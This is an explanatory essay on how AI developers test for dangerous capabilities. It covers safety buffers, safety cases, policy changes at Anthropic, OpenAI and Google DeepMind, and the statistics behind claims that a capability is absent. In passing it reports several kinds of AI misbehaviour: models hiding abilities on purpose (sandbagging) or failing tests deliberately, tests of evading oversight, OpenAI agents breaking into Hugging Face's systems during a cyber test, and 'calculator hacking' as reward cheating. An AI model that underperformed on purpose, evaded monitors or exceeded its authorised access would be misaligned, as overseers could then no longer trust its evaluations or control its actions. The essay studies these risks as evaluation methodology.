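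Experts then had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system without hints. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had an attack that worked on the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, changed the finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests, so the finding still depends on how one interprets "many" and "well-protected".

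One success was enough to show that Astra could break into that browser, whereas a failure would have shown much less. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper one. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

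### The safety buffer

Developers test at intervals, so a model that is safe today may cross the threshold before the next test. To allow for this, a developer can leave a gap, called a safety buffer, by acting when the model masters an easier skill that the developer expects to appear first.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, originally required a sixfold buffer. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It tested again after each fourfold increase, so a sixfold buffer would have left some room at the next test. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

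A buffer fails if the gap is smaller than the developer thought, or if the same underlying improvement produces the easy and the dangerous skill together. Barnett and Thiergart add that a new way of using a model can improve both skills at once without further training. A developer can also change the threshold that triggers the alarm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to update an "alert threshold" that a model has reached if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This may be the right correction for a threshold that was too sensitive, but it also means that the company chooses the margin after seeing the data.

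### Three claims that sound alike

An electric car emits no nitrogen oxides because it burns nothing. A modern diesel emits few because its catalyst removes them, and it needs checks for as long as it is on the road. A developer who says that a model poses little biological risk may likewise mean quite different things:

- the model cannot do it;
- the model adds little to what people can already do;
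- safeguards stop people from using the ability.

To show that a model cannot do something, the developer has to test a version that has no safety training but has the tools and extra training a realistic attacker could add. The claim then holds even if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It no longer holds once someone finds a better way to use the model.

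To show that a model adds little risk, the developer has to compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the result depends on what the second group may use. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company include other companies' public models in this baseline, since one more model adds little risk if those are as capable and as poorly protected. But if every developer uses the others' latest models as its baseline, each can truthfully say that its own model adds little risk while their combined danger grows. A fixed baseline avoids this. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Its policy also requires approval from the board and an independent trust if an argument about added risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

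Evidence that safeguards work comes from attacks on the finished product and from how quickly the developer detects and repairs a breach. On a set of deliberately difficult requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers succeed, because OpenAI has further filters behind the model. The refusal rate also doesn't measure the model's ability to carry out attacks, since the same model had broken into a browser. A developer that publishes its model's weights can hardly claim that safeguards prevent misuse, because users can then train the refusals away.

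### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues brought the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They distinguished four arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which works out the inability argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, the main claim is that the model lacks any cyber ability that would pose an unacceptable risk, and it rests on four others:

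1. The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
2. For each of them, a model that fails the proxy tasks could not cause the harm.
3. The tests gave the model at least as much help as an attacker could.
4. The model failed the tasks.

All four have to be true. If the four are independent and a reviewer is 90% confident in each, the reviewer's confidence that all are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. To reach 95% overall, the reviewer would need to be almost 99% confident in each. The template's main benefit over a table of test scores is that it shows which of the four is weakest.

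Others have since applied the argument to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own circumstances. They argued that a model that cannot do these things could hardly cause severe harm by scheming, and they found no worrying level of either skill in the models they tested. This approach avoids having to establish the model's goals, but a scheming model might fail the tests on purpose.

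Researchers have also written safety cases arguing that a model is safe even if it has a dangerous ability. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) argues this from monitoring and restrictions, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) does so from how hard it is to defeat a product's protections. Developers will need such arguments for any dangerous ability that their models turn out to have.

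### From "ruled out" to "a strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in how people use it. The company had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the skills were missing, make a serious attempt to draw those skills out, and forecast up to the next round of testing. If any part failed, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

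Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger protections against theft and misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, as it had for every earlier model. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do so. A drug fails in the same way when its upper confidence bound lies above the margin, even though nobody has shown that it does harm.

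Eight days earlier, Anthropic had dropped the requirement that its stronger protections against theft withstand employees with privileged access to the model. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that theft by the few insiders capable of it added little. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic eased the requirement just before it had to meet it.

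In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now recommends that any developer whose model can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers would now have to show what people will manage to do with the model, rather than what the model can do, so good safeguards can satisfy the standard even if the model has the dangerous capability. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone, arguing that a careful developer who stops while others continue only lets them take the lead. For these weapons, it promises to keep the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 or replace them with better ones.

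In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers this a broken promise on which people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund are less critical, partly because a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

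"Strong" and "significantly" are not defined numerically. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In 2024 it had already stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests may miss new risks and go out of date quickly. OpenAI's retired tests show that both problems are real, but without a fixed test an outsider cannot check whether the developer changed its standard after seeing the result.

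### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind still claim

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, and OpenAI now makes absence claims for Astra in two of them: that the model is below Critical in biology and chemistry, and below High in the ability to speed up AI research. It makes no such claim in cybersecurity, where it relies on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. The system cards give many of these details, but only after the results are known. OpenAI plans to revise the framework.

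Google DeepMind's framework depends more heavily on absence claims. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. If an assessment places a model below every level the company has defined, the risk counts as acceptable, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to add much to it. Only a model that reaches one of the "critical" levels needs a safety case. The inability claim therefore gets the less formal argument, although it lets a model through with no further safeguards under the framework. The 2026 version added lower levels in some areas to cover significant but less severe risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes this change but finds that the framework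 still relies on internal judgement.

### Do costly thresholds discourage honesty?

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one meant expensive protections or even a pause. The company could avoid declaring this without lying, because the choice of proxy tasks, the pass mark and the reading of a borderline result all leave room for judgement. Icelandic employers used similar freedom to add factors until their pay gaps disappeared.

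OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence on the other side. It published its doubts about Astra the day after reaching them, before it had finished testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the burdens of the stricter rules, including paused experiments and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Anthropic also accepted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive.

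Neither case is conclusive. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because that summer its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. That incident, not the threshold, led to a two-week pause in training. Astra was on sale less than four weeks after the announcement, so the declaration caused a delay and extra expense but no ban. Outsiders also learn of a threshold crossing only if the company announces it.

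If crossing a threshold had no consequences, companies would have little reason to hide it, but the threshold would no longer protect anyone. Williams and Freund accept that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they still prefer an honest policy to a commitment it would not have kept. Drug makers have at least as strong a motive to play down a bad result, but the FDA decides whether the upper bound is below the margin. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another company officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

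## What a test with no dangerous results shows

If a model fails every proxy task its developer has chosen, the developer has a clean record, a set of test results in which the dangerous outcome never occurred. What this record proves depends mostly on the number of trials, and developers often have fewer trials than they think.

### An exact test for a missing capability

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat the question as a one-sided test of the kind that drug regulators use. The model has an unknown probability *p* of succeeding in a single trial, and the developer names a threshold *p*₀, which serves as the margin. The test presumes that *p* is at least *p*₀. After *n* independent trials with *k* successes, the developer calculates how often a model exactly at the threshold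 would do that badly:

P(*k* or fewer successes) = sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*₀^*i* × (1 − *p*₀)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials succeed. If the sum is 5% or less, the developer may conclude that *p* is below *p*₀. With no successes, the sum is just (1 − *p*₀)^*n*, the expression behind the rule of three. The test is exact because it adds up the true probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve, which fits badly when successes are rare. If *p*₀ is 1%, the developer needs 299 trials with no success, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two.

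Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An evaluation can be too small for any result to support the claim. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 61% chance of recording no successes in 50 trials. Even a result of no successes would show only that the rate is below 5.8%, at 95% confidence, so a developer who plans 50 trials cannot show that it is below 1%. A policy claim may also imply a threshold much stricter than 1% without naming one, for instance when a developer calls a risk negligible although thousands of people can each try many times.

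Developers like to look at results as they come in, but extending a test in response can make it too easy to pass. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials at the 1% threshold, with no successes allowed, then sees one success and extends the run to 473 trials because a plan of that length allows one. A model with a true success rate of 1% would pass either plan alone about 5% of the time, but it would pass the combined procedure 7.6% of the time.

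A sequential test allows for such looks from the start. The version that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, the sequential probability ratio test, compares the threshold with a rate that the developer would consider harmless, say 0.1%. After every trial, the tester updates the ratio between the probability of the results so far at 0.1% and their probability at 1%:

- if the model fails the task, the ratio grows by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
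- if the model succeeds, the ratio shrinks by a factor of 0.001/0.01, or one tenth.

The tester concludes that the capability is absent once the ratio reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the true rate is 1% or more. If the ratio falls low enough, the tester stops and the claim fails. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, 30% fewer than the 473 required by the fixed plan that allows one success. Each success adds about 255 trials to the number needed to pass. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The saving comes from stopping early while still allowing for an occasional success, since a fixed plan that allows none needs only 299 trials.

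### How far a clean record should move a reviewer

A reviewer may also want to know how much a clean record should change an existing opinion. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives harmful responses at a worrying rate *p*ᵤ, and under the other at an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, which Kaur usually sets at half of *p*ᵤ. For *n* clean trials the ratio is

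Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

To update the odds that the rate is worrying, the reviewer multiplies them by Λ. If Λ is close to 1, the record is about equally likely under both hypotheses and should barely change those odds.

Suppose a reviewer considers the two hypotheses equally likely, then sees clean responses to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. If the worrying rate is 1% and the other is 0.5%, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.07, and the probability of the worrying rate drops from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability drops only to 44%. At 0.01% and 0.005%, the reviewer learns almost nothing, because the probability drops only to 49%.

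The same 520 responses also give an upper confidence bound, which requires no second hypothesis or prior opinion. Solving the equation behind the rule of three, (1 − *p*)^520 = 0.05, gives a bound of 0.57%, or about one harmful response in 174. A developer can report such a bound however few trials it ran, but a bound of one in 174 cannot rule out a harmful event that is a thousand times rarer.

Kaur calculates how many clean trials each standard of evidence requires. The last three columns give the factor by which the odds of the worrying rate fall, again compared with half that rate.

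| Rate to guard against | False certification below 5% | Odds fall by 2 | Odds fall by 10 | Odds fall by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, a reviewer who starts from even odds should approve the release only once the odds of danger are below 1 in 100. The eight public test collections that Kaur examined have at most 2,100 items, which is enough for every column at a rate of 1 in 100 but for none at 1 in 10,000. It is harder for a developer to show an improvement over its last model, because detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts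 for each model.

A single harmful response can count for or against the model, depending on the question. If the question is whether the rate of harmful responses is 1% or 0.5%, one in 520 favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one success that testers can reproduce almost proves that it can. Even a long series of tests without a success is weak evidence that it can't, because the model may produce the output only under an unusual prompt.

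### Rates too low for any feasible test

Because the required number of trials grows as the rate falls, every budget has a rate below which testing stops being useful. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone would run and asks only that the odds fall by half. The lowest rate that a clean record can then address is

*p* ≈ ln 2/(100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about 1 in 72,000. If the odds have to fall by a factor of 100, the limit rises to about 1 in 11,000. Below it, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not assert that biological or chemical misuse lies below the limit, since nobody has measured those rates well.

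The ceiling of 100,000 runs is a judgement about budgets. Testers could exceed it for short replies that another model can grade automatically. But GPT-6 Astra needed 41 hours to break into the official release of a browser, and 100,000 independent runs of that length would take nearly 470 years of running time.

Researchers have tried to estimate rare events without waiting for them to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, and extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small set to the far larger number that users will send. The extrapolation depends on future queries resembling past ones.

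*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on an engineering method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is split into five stages, each of which one case in ten passes, so about 100,000 samples can replace 10 million. But defining the stages requires labelled examples of failures to measure how close a case comes to failing, and a developer that has never seen the dangerous capability has none.

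### Why 500 prompts may be worth far fewer

All these figures assume independent trials. Testers often write prompts by varying a small number of templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 520 prompts form 52 clusters of ten and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample is about 274. By the rule of three, the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%.

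This is only an approximation, and Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between clusters. For the same example, it gives a bound of about 0.8%. If the results within each cluster were always identical, the developer would effectively have 52 trials and a bound of 5.6%.

Measured correlations can be large. In an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with their users, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.17 among responses to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 responses gave as much information as about 1,716 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial machines, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 among them. The whole test gave as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions.

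A correlation measured for one outcome may be wrong for another. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes a set of 1,000 observations that were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median score and about 621 for estimating the score that only the top 5% exceed. A developer testing for a rare and dangerous success therefore needs the correlation for that success, but can't calculate it from a test in which none occurred. The developer has to take a value from an easier task or a more capable model and explain why it should apply.

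Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates clusters too. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on an early model, Claude 2, described 328 prompts, four of which had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Counted by prompt, the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

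Extra samples help measure a model's accuracy on the questions in a test. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes this from the model's accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider confidence interval because the testers might have picked other questions. A developer that asks 30 questions a thousand times each will know almost exactly how the model does on those 30, but will still know little about how it would do on others like them.

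### When a hundred probes are one trial

Skilled testers try a prompt, study the answer and adapt the next prompt, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur counts a whole testing campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before it. A second trial requires a fresh start with a different tester or random seed and no information shared between the two trials.

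The upper bound depends on whether prompts or experts are counted as trials. If five experts each send 100 prompts and none succeeds, counting prompts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the chance that the next prompt succeeds, while counting experts gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that the next such expert succeeds. Only the second figure is relevant to a determined attacker, who will also adapt.

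Five campaigns can still be better evidence than 500 fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then reduces the odds of danger by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no dangerous results if the worrying rate were 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, five failed campaigns would reduce the odds by less than the single failure in the first case. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't make an attack method a good test, and a developer can learn these percentages only by trying the method on models whose abilities it already knows.

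### Several capabilities at once

A developer rarely tests for just one dangerous capability. Suppose it tests for ten, with 299 trials each, and the model's true success rate on every one is exactly 1%. For each capability, the model has a 5% chance of failing every trial. If the developer announces a success rate below 1% whenever that happens, it has a 40% chance of making at least one false announcement.

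The Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include in their method, divides the permitted error among the claims. With ten claims, each test may wrongly pass a dangerous capability only 0.5% of the time:

*n* = ln(0.05/10)/ln(0.99) = 527.2, so 528 trials per capability

The total is 5,280 trials instead of 2,990. The approximate formula from Colombi and colleagues, ln(*m*/0.05)/*n*, gives nearly the same number. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the tests' results are related.

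A developer can avoid the correction by making only one claim, that the model lacks all ten capabilities, and withdrawing it if any of the ten tests fails. If the claim is false, at least one capability is present at 1% or more, and that capability would pass its own test at most 5% of the time. So 299 trials per capability are enough. A developer needs 528 trials per capability if it wants to keep the claims that passed after others have failed, as developers usually do when they classify a model separately for each kind of risk.

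### Test prompts and real requests

Volkswagen's laboratory results were precise but didn't show what its cars emitted on the road. A test with no dangerous results can have the same limitation, because its upper bound on the rate of dangerous responses applies only to prompts like those in the test. If real users ask for things the test hardly covers, the rate in real use could be far above that bound.

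Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Some difference is to be expected, because the messages came from ordinary users and attacks ought to look different from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

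OpenAI has tried testing unreleased models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an existing model, removed the last reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. They then compared the rates of bad replies with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

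The replayed conversations correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time when its true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. For forbidden content, such as sexual material, they were right 92% of the time, while prompts that OpenAI had selected for being difficult, which cover only such content, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error was for a form of cheating known as "calculator hacking", where the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the true figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment, including the tools available to the model, differed from the real one.

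An error of that size would invalidate an absence claim, because a simulation might appear to rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 when the true rate was 1 in 500. Before looking at the data, Williams and colleagues did state one absence claim in proper form, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations without any such behaviour.

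Replays are useful for detecting misbehaviour that ordinary users encounter. They are less useful for assessing the risk of weapons or cyberattacks, because the people who might attempt these are a tiny share of users and may never have used the earlier model.

### Tasks with several steps

Many dangerous tasks consist of steps that a model must complete in order, such as finding a flaw in a system, exploiting it and staying undetected. A model may complete all the steps so rarely that testers learn little by running the whole task. Instead, they can set up the situation at the start of each step, or milestone, and let the model try from there.

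Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, ask what such a test reveals about someone who keeps trying. They take a task with four milestones and ten failed runs at each, and require the chance of completing the task to be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An "attempt" here is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what a failure erases:

- if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the record supports the 1% limit for up to 169 attempts;
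- if the model keeps every milestone it has passed, the record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

The difference follows from the arithmetic. Ten failures at one milestone alone leave a success rate of 31% plausible, but 40 failures in a row make it very unlikely that all four rates are that high. The worst plausible case has the same rate *p* at each milestone:

(1 − *p*)^40 = 0.025, so *p* = 8.8%

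If a failure erases all progress, the model has to pass all four milestones in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of at least one is at most 166 × 0.006%, or just under 1%. A computer-assisted calculation that also accounts for the attempts used up in failed runs raises the limit to 185 attempts.

If the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes across all its attempts. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and over 1% in 11.

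The gap widens quickly with more attempts. To keep the chance of completion below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean runs if a failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if it erases none. Many digital tasks are closer to the second case, because an agent can save its files and continue the next day. Getting past a burglar alarm that locks everyone out after one mistake is closer to the first. Developers therefore need to justify their assumption about lost progress as carefully as their test results.

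In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a four-milestone task, and both failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. The researchers reported that a single complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 times, but they made no claim about repeated attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the model's chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this "transport assumption", which can fail if the model learns from its earlier attempts, or if the situation the testers prepared is harder than the one the model would have created for itself. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route to the goal and no way to skip a milestone.

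Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also underestimate a model's chance of completing the whole task if the steps share a cause of success. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the model starts with an insight that makes all four steps easy, and in the rest it can do none of them. A test that starts afresh at each milestone would measure a success rate of 8.8% for each step. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.006%, but the true chance of completing the task is 8.8%, about 1,500 times higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone methods can underestimate how often a model completes the whole task.

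### Failures that nobody has named

The tests so far look for outcomes defined in advance. An AI agent that can run programs and use the internet may fail in ways nobody has listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen.

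The bound from Li and colleagues covers the total probability of all unseen failures, while the one that Colombi and colleagues derived covers only the most likely of them. A thousand unseen failures, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, may together affect one session in ten.

In their procedure, an imaginary gambler repeatedly bets that the remaining chance of a new failure is below a chosen limit. The gambler gains money after each session without a new kind of failure and loses money for each new kind found. Once the gambler has enough money, the testers can stop. The guarantee holds throughout testing, so the testers may check the bound after each session without the problem that spoiled the extended run of 473 trials.

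Li and colleagues tried the procedure on records of 5,001 sessions in which real people used AI coding agents. Another AI model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 kinds. When sessions were drawn at random from this collection, it took about 3,045 on average to bring the bound below 10%. Even this modest assurance took so much testing because coding agents fail in very many ways. The method was not especially cautious, since the true chance of a new kind of failure was still not far below 10% at that point.

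The bound gives every failure the same weight, so a deleted file counts as much as a leaked password. Li and colleagues point out that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on expected damage if an event too rare to detect could cause unlimited harm. For catastrophic capabilities, their bound can indicate when testers have stopped finding much that is new, but it cannot show that whatever they haven't found is harmless.

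### The claims that a clean record permits

A success rate means little unless we know how many tries people will make. If the upper bound after *n* clean trials is 3/*n*, someone who makes *n*/4 tries could plausibly have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the person's chance is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 clean trials for each try the person makes. The figures in the table apply only if the trials are independent, the conditions are realistic and the success rate is the same on each try.

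| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Tries that could give an even chance of success | Tries for which the chance stays below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7 | none |
| 300 | 1% | 69 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 700 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 7,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 70,000 | 1,000 |

If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 30 trials, its developer can say that the model usually fails. After 300 trials without a success, the developer can say that a person who tries once to get the model to do the task will almost certainly fail, but not that a person who tries every day for ten weeks will. After 3,000, it can say that someone who tries ten times will almost certainly fail too. Even 300,000 are not enough to say that a thousand people who try ten times each will almost certainly all fail, and no number of trials can show that the model "cannot"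 do the task.

The developer also has to use the right number of trials when reading the table. Five hundred related prompts may be equivalent to only a few independent trials, which would put them near the top of the table, and five expert campaigns are too few for even the first row. Outsiders can seldom adjust for related trials themselves. In nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials needed to interpret it.

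## Checking that a test drew out the model's full ability

If a model fails all 3,000 trials of a dangerous task, its testers have shown that it seldom succeeds with the prompts, tools and time they provided. An attacker may have better prompts and tools, or more time. The developer therefore also has to justify its elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Running more trials with the same weak prompts won't help with that.

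### Why an ability has no fixed success rate

Kaur points out that the same model can have different harm rates depending on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how testers draw their samples.

The simplest way a test can understate a model's ability is by allowing too few attempts. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts will probably fail on a single try but has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

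A test can also understate a model's ability if the model gives up early. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026) quotes the first results in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*: Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than the older Opus 4.6, at a much lower cost. The researchers read the records and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit. Its lower score may therefore reflect less persistence rather than less skill, and an attacker could tell it to continue.

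Tools can also raise a score. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, keep notes and correct its mistakes. Scaffolds remain a key factor in the best results, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the industry association techUK of work by the British government body that tests new models.

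### How far better elicitation raises a score

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the clearest measurements, from an experiment on hidden abilities. The team trained a model repeatedly on one worked solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and then retested it on the whole set of tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Elicitation | Gain in percentage points |
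|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its hacking skill | 78 hacking exercises | Better prompts | 8 |
| Trained to hide its hacking skill | 78 hacking exercises | One worked solution | 35 |
| Not hiding anything | Hard science questions | One worked solution | 10 |
| Small model, not hiding anything | Reasoning puzzles | One worked solution | 10 |

The last two rows matter even to a developer who is sure that its model isn't hiding any ability, because ordinary testing understated those models' abilities by about 10 points. Some claims of absence rest on smaller margins. In one of the tests behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology, the model scored 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. The scales differ, but a modest gain from better elicitation would have taken Astra past the mark.

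Training can also teach a model something new. Most of the models scored nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence. That score is weak evidence of their general ability to play.

Developers also have to allow for improvements that come after the test, as Anthropic did first with its sixfold buffer and later with forecasts. If a developer wants to claim a success rate below 1% and thinks that better tools could raise the rate tenfold before it tests again, it has to show a rate below 0.1% today. That takes about 3,000 trials without a success, instead of 300.

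Tenfold is not an extreme assumption, since better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of software flaw fourteenfold. But multiplying the measured success rate is a poor guide when the model has never succeeded. If it fails only because it lacks one tool, supplying that tool may raise its success rate from zero to a high value.

### A positive control for an AI test

A developer can use a positive control, as heart-rhythm studies do, by running its test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the test finds it. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none publish the detection rate. Without this rate, nobody can tell how strongly a failure to find the ability in another model suggests that it is absent.

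Suppose a procedure detects a capable model with probability *q* and never reports an ability that isn't there. A capable model then passes with probability 1 − *q* and an incapable one always passes, so by the likelihood ratio from the previous section, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1 − *q*.

| Detection rate on capable models | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the model is capable, if the reviewer first thought 50% | If the reviewer first thought 20% |
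|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 41% | 15% |

If a test procedure has a detection rate of 90%, finding nothing is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the rate is 30%, a reviewer who was undecided before the test is still nearly undecided after it. To match one negative result from the better procedure, the developer would need seven from the weaker one, assuming each run has an independent chance of success. If the testers lack a necessary tool, all seven runs will fail for the same reason.

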